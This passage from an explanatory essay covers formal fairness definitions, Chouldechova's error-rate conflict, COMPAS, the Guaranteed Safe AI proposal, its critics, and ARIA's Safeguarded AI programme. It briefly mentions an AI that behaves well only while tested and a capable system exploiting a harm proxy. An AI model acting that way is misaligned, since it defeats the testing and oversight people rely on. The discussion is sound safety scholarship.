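A verifier can check this for a small network, and the symbols are clearly grounded if the protected attribute has its own column, as age does in the earlier credit example.

A program can satisfy the formula and still accept groups at very different rates if it uses features that correlate with the attribute. Suppose a bank has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 900 in group A but only 100 in group B live in the north of the city. If the bank lends to everyone in the north and no one else, it accepts 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The formula is still true, because changing an applicant's group but not their address never changes the decision. Any program that isn't given the applicant's group satisfies the formula automatically.

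The bank could delete the address, but income, occupation and schooling may also correlate with the group, and a network can combine them to make a good guess at an applicant's group. Deleting everything that correlates with the group might leave too little information to judge whether an applicant will repay.

A more careful definition would change the applicant's group together with everything that depends on it. For example, we would need to know whether this applicant would have lived in the north if she had belonged to the other group. A causal model, which represents what affects what, can express this question exactly. But someone has to build the model and decide whether a difference in income between the groups is a legitimate reason for a refusal or part of the unfairness, and the bank's critics and its lawyers would probably disagree about both.

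### Error rates that cannot all match

Other definitions compare a program's mistakes across groups. Suppose the bank's program flags applicants it expects to default, and the bank refuses them. Three demands seem reasonable:

- **Equal precision (PPV).** The same share of flagged applicants in each group would really have defaulted.
- **Equal miss rates (FNR).** The program overlooks the same share of defaulters in each group.
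- **Equal false-positive rates (FPR).** It wrongly flags the same share of the people who would have repaid.

In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed that these rates depend on one another. In a group of N people, let p be the share who would default.

1. The program correctly flags N × p × (1 − FNR) people.
2. For each of them, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. At a precision of 80%, for example, that is one for every four.
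3. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the N × (1 − p) people who would repay gives the false-positive rate.

The result is

`FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)`

If precision and miss rates are equal, the last two factors are the same for both groups. The first factor depends only on how many people default. The table shows an example with 80% precision and a 20% miss rate in both groups.

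| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A reliable applicant in group A is four times as likely to be refused as one in group B, although the program is equally precise for both groups and catches the same share of defaulters in each. The bank can equalise the false-positive rates only by giving up equal precision or equal miss rates. To lower group A's rate to 5% at the same precision, the program would have to miss 80% of that group's defaulters instead of 20%. To keep the same miss rate, it would need a precision of 94% for group A, which the available data may not allow. The bank could also raise group B's rate to 20% by lowering its precision there to 50%, but this would hurt group B without helping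 anyone in group A.

The conflict disappears if both groups default at the same rate or if the program never flags anyone wrongly. This includes the case where the bank approves everybody, because the program then flags no one.

Chouldechova's work followed a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had rated Black defendants as higher-risk almost twice as often as white ones. The developer replied that the scores were about equally predictive for both groups. Both statements can be true when the recorded rates of reoffending differ between the groups. Those rates also had a grounding problem, because they were based on arrests, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct.

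Sceptics can reasonably conclude that nobody will write a single formula for `fair` and prove that a program satisfies it. Defenders of formal methods can answer that a few lines of algebra revealed a conflict that the word had obscured. If a bank publishes which rate it equalises, its customers can also check whether it does so and object to the choice. But the algebra doesn't help the bank choose a rate, which is what people were arguing about.

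### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal for formal safety tries to work with unsettled words instead of waiting for exact definitions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI systems in critical roles need quantitative guarantees, because tests can miss serious failures and a deceptive system might behave well only while someone is testing it. Their design has three parts:

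- A *world model* predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, including how uncertain those predictions are.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* checks an output against the specification, using the world model, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation.

This is a conditional guarantee on a very large scale. With a world model, a rule can cover what happens to people as well as what a network outputs. But the rule still needs a word for the outcomes to avoid.

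Dalrymple and colleagues are more cautious about such words than the name of their proposal suggests. They rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3. At level 4, the formula is logical but trained networks supply some of its concepts, much like the specification networks of the third view. Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" a vague predicate because people disagree about its edge cases. They also warn that a measurable proxy for harm may fail once a capable system optimises for it, as learned rewards can, a pattern researchers call Goodhart's law.

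One of their remedies is a conservative specification, a condition that is sufficient for safety even though some safe actions violate it. Another is to use several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them. A verifier could then require a plan to be harmless under every candidate definition of harm. This is sensible for a household robot that isn't sure whether moving a knife is dangerous, because it can usually leave the knife alone. It doesn't help the bank, which wrongs somebody whichever way it errs. To satisfy all three error-rate definitions at once, the bank would have to make perfect predictions, which it can't do, or adopt a policy like approving everyone.

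A distribution over definitions avoids this deadlock but raises another question. Suppose the designers give a weight of 0.9 to definitions under which a plan is harmless and 0.1 to one under which it is harmful. The verifier can then report a 10% probability of harm even if the plan's effects are certain. That number measures disagreement about a word, and it isn't obvious that people should accept it on the same terms as a 10% risk of an accident.

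### A formal definition of harm

Dalrymple and colleagues also offer a definition of harm, based on causal models. The model assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, and each situation a default utility, which represents what would normally be expected there. An event causes harm if two conditions hold:

1. It led to an outcome with a utility below the default.
2. A different event would have led to a better outcome.

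Under the definition, the car clearly harms the woman in the dark coat when it hits her. If her injuries leave her at 0.2, and people who cross a street can expect 0.9, then she is worse off than she could expect to be, which meets the first condition. If braking would have left her at 0.9, the second condition is met too.

Suppose the bank refuses a loan. The applicant's outcome is 0.4, and the loan would have raised it to 0.7, so the second condition holds. The first condition, that her outcome is below the default, depends on how the default is set. If the default is her life without the loan, it is 0.4, and the refusal did not harm her. If the default is what a qualified applicant normally gets, it is 0.7, and the refusal harmed her. Choosing between these numbers means deciding whether she was entitled to expect the loan. This is the same dispute about fairness, and someone must settle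 it before applying the definition.

The simplified account of causation also has trouble when either of two causes would be enough to produce the harm. If two factories each release enough poison to kill the fish in a river, the fish would still have died if only one had done so, so neither counts as the cause. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the full definition of causation is more complicated. They present their definition of harm as a starting point and describe applying it in a complex world model as "to put it mildly, a challenge".

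Unlike most accounts of harm, this definition is one a program could compute, and an auditor can see where the value judgements are. Someone would still have to defend the utilities and defaults for every situation the system might meet, and open texture makes it unlikely that anyone could list those situations beforehand.

### Critics and replies

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, doubts that anyone can specify the harms that matter most. One of the proposal's examples is a machine that synthesises DNA and provably keeps the risk of harmful uses below a bound. Dickson objects that the proof would require a full specification of harm, and that a DNA sequence can do harm in very different ways, such as by forming the genome of a new virus or by being inserted into a human cell. Misinformation is even harder to specify, because a genuine photograph can mislead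 people when shown out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where a user will post an answer.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that the three-part design only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

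Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a specification only has to mark out states the system must not enter, rather than capture human preferences as a whole, and that it can err on the side of caution. For example, to guarantee that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to compare every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair would let the virus in. This doesn't require simulating a human body. Such a conservative test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only infection, so a sequence that encodes a toxin would need a separate test.

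Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests something simpler in the discussion below Ammann's post. A biosafety board would keep a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would make only those. Software can check exactly whether a sequence is on the list. The proof then doesn't depend on a definition of harm, because the board has already judged case by case what is harmful. This is the kind of checkable proxy that proponents of the fifth view recommend. It seems the most practical of these suggestions, though every new medicine would have to wait for the board's approval.

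Ammann also concedes that guaranteed safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. The approach suits power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. Ammann adds that many narrow applications could together protect a good deal of critical infrastructure, and that an explicit specification at least lets outsiders see what a system has to satisfy.

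Hatfield-Dodds answered that advocates use closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but cite the dangers of advanced AI in general to argue that it is important. This is the strongest criticism, because the domains Ammann gives up are the ones in which people most need words like "harm" and "fair". Success with power grids would therefore be valuable, but would provide little evidence about whether those words can be defined formally.

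### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding these ideas through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. David Dalrymple, the proposal's lead author, launched the programme, and Ammann now directs it. It originally aimed to show that AI could do useful work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

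The plan has changed since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had stopped selecting teams to develop specialised AI for the programme because general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), reports that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and verification. Applications will begin with cybersecurity, where an American defence programme had already shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks, including attacks on a helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

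Ammann's published reasons for moving from AI in general to firewalls are faster AI progress and a lower chance of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. Neither concerns the grounding of symbols or the definition of values, so they don't support a sceptic who might read the move as an admission that nobody could specify harm. Success with firewalls wouldn't settle the dispute about value words either, because many of the properties that matter for a firewall concern data that software can read exactly.

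The revised thesis gives specifications a larger role. If AI systems write the proofs and a small trusted program checks them, the remaining errors will mostly be in the specifications and assumptions, which Ammann says people have to understand and audit. The programme therefore funds tools that help people express what they want and that look for edge cases and hidden assumptions.

One example in the thesis suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome *relative to doing nothing*. This makes doing nothing the default in the definition of harm. For the bank, doing nothing means making no loan, so a refusal could never count as harm. For a power grid, doing nothing might mean a blackout, so even a poor controller could pass. A proof checker would accept either specification, so an auditor would have to notice these problems.

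ARIA also funds six teams to connect the technical work with society, according to its page *Safeguarded AI*. One studies how to combine people's preferences about AI safety, another develops ways for the public to deliberate about specifications, and a third works on AI that follows the law. Ammann's stated aim is for specifications to reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

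Voting alone may not achieve this. Suppose three people rank the definitions of a fair lender as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Equal precision | Equal miss rates | Equal false positives |
| Ben | Equal miss rates | Equal false positives | Equal precision |
| Cara | Equal false positives | Equal precision | Equal miss rates |

Two of the three prefer equal precision to equal miss rates, two prefer equal miss rates to equal false positives, and two prefer equal false positives to equal precision. Whichever definition they adopt, a majority would prefer another. They could still choose one by bargaining or drawing lots, or talk until somebody's ranking changes. The specification would then be based on a procedure that people accept, not on a discovery about what "fair" means.

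### Translating written norms into logic

A public or a parliament will probably write its decisions in ordinary language, and someone then has to translate them into formulas. Language models can help, but their results so far are mixed. *NeuroSTAR* achieved 83.9% accuracy on the timing of Virginia's traffic statutes. At that rate, a car that had to obey ten such sections would have all ten timings right only about 17% of the time, if errors were independent. *NeuroNL2LTL*, which had to match the meaning of whole formulas, scored much lower, so people still have to check the translations.

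Checking is harder than comparing two lines of text, because formulas that look different can have the same meaning. Take the norm "The bank must not refuse an applicant who has repaid an earlier loan unless her income has fallen." Two correct translations are

`(repaid ∧ ¬income_fell) → ¬refuse`

`(repaid ∧ refuse) → income_fell`

Both forbid exactly one combination: she repaid, her income didn't fall, and the bank refused her. But some readers would take "unless" to mean that the bank *must* refuse if her income has fallen:

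`repaid → (refuse ↔ income_fell)`

This formula differs from the other two in only one of the eight possible combinations. A solver can immediately find that case, in which an applicant has repaid a loan, has lost income and gets a new loan anyway. An official who has never studied logic can decide whether the norm was meant to forbid that. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend using AI this way, with a model proposing specifications and generating cases where two candidates differ. This is a promising way to catch mistakes in the logic, but it finds only differences that the chosen symbols can express, between candidates that someone has proposed.

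Even a perfect translation into logic would leave value words undefined. If a statute requires drivers to keep to a reasonable speed, a model can translate it faithfully as `G reasonable_speed`. The formula has the right timing and logical form, and would score full marks on a test of translation. But a court would still have to decide whether 50 km/h was reasonable on a wet road outside a school, and until someone makes such decisions, a detector for `reasonable_speed` has no correct labels to learn from.
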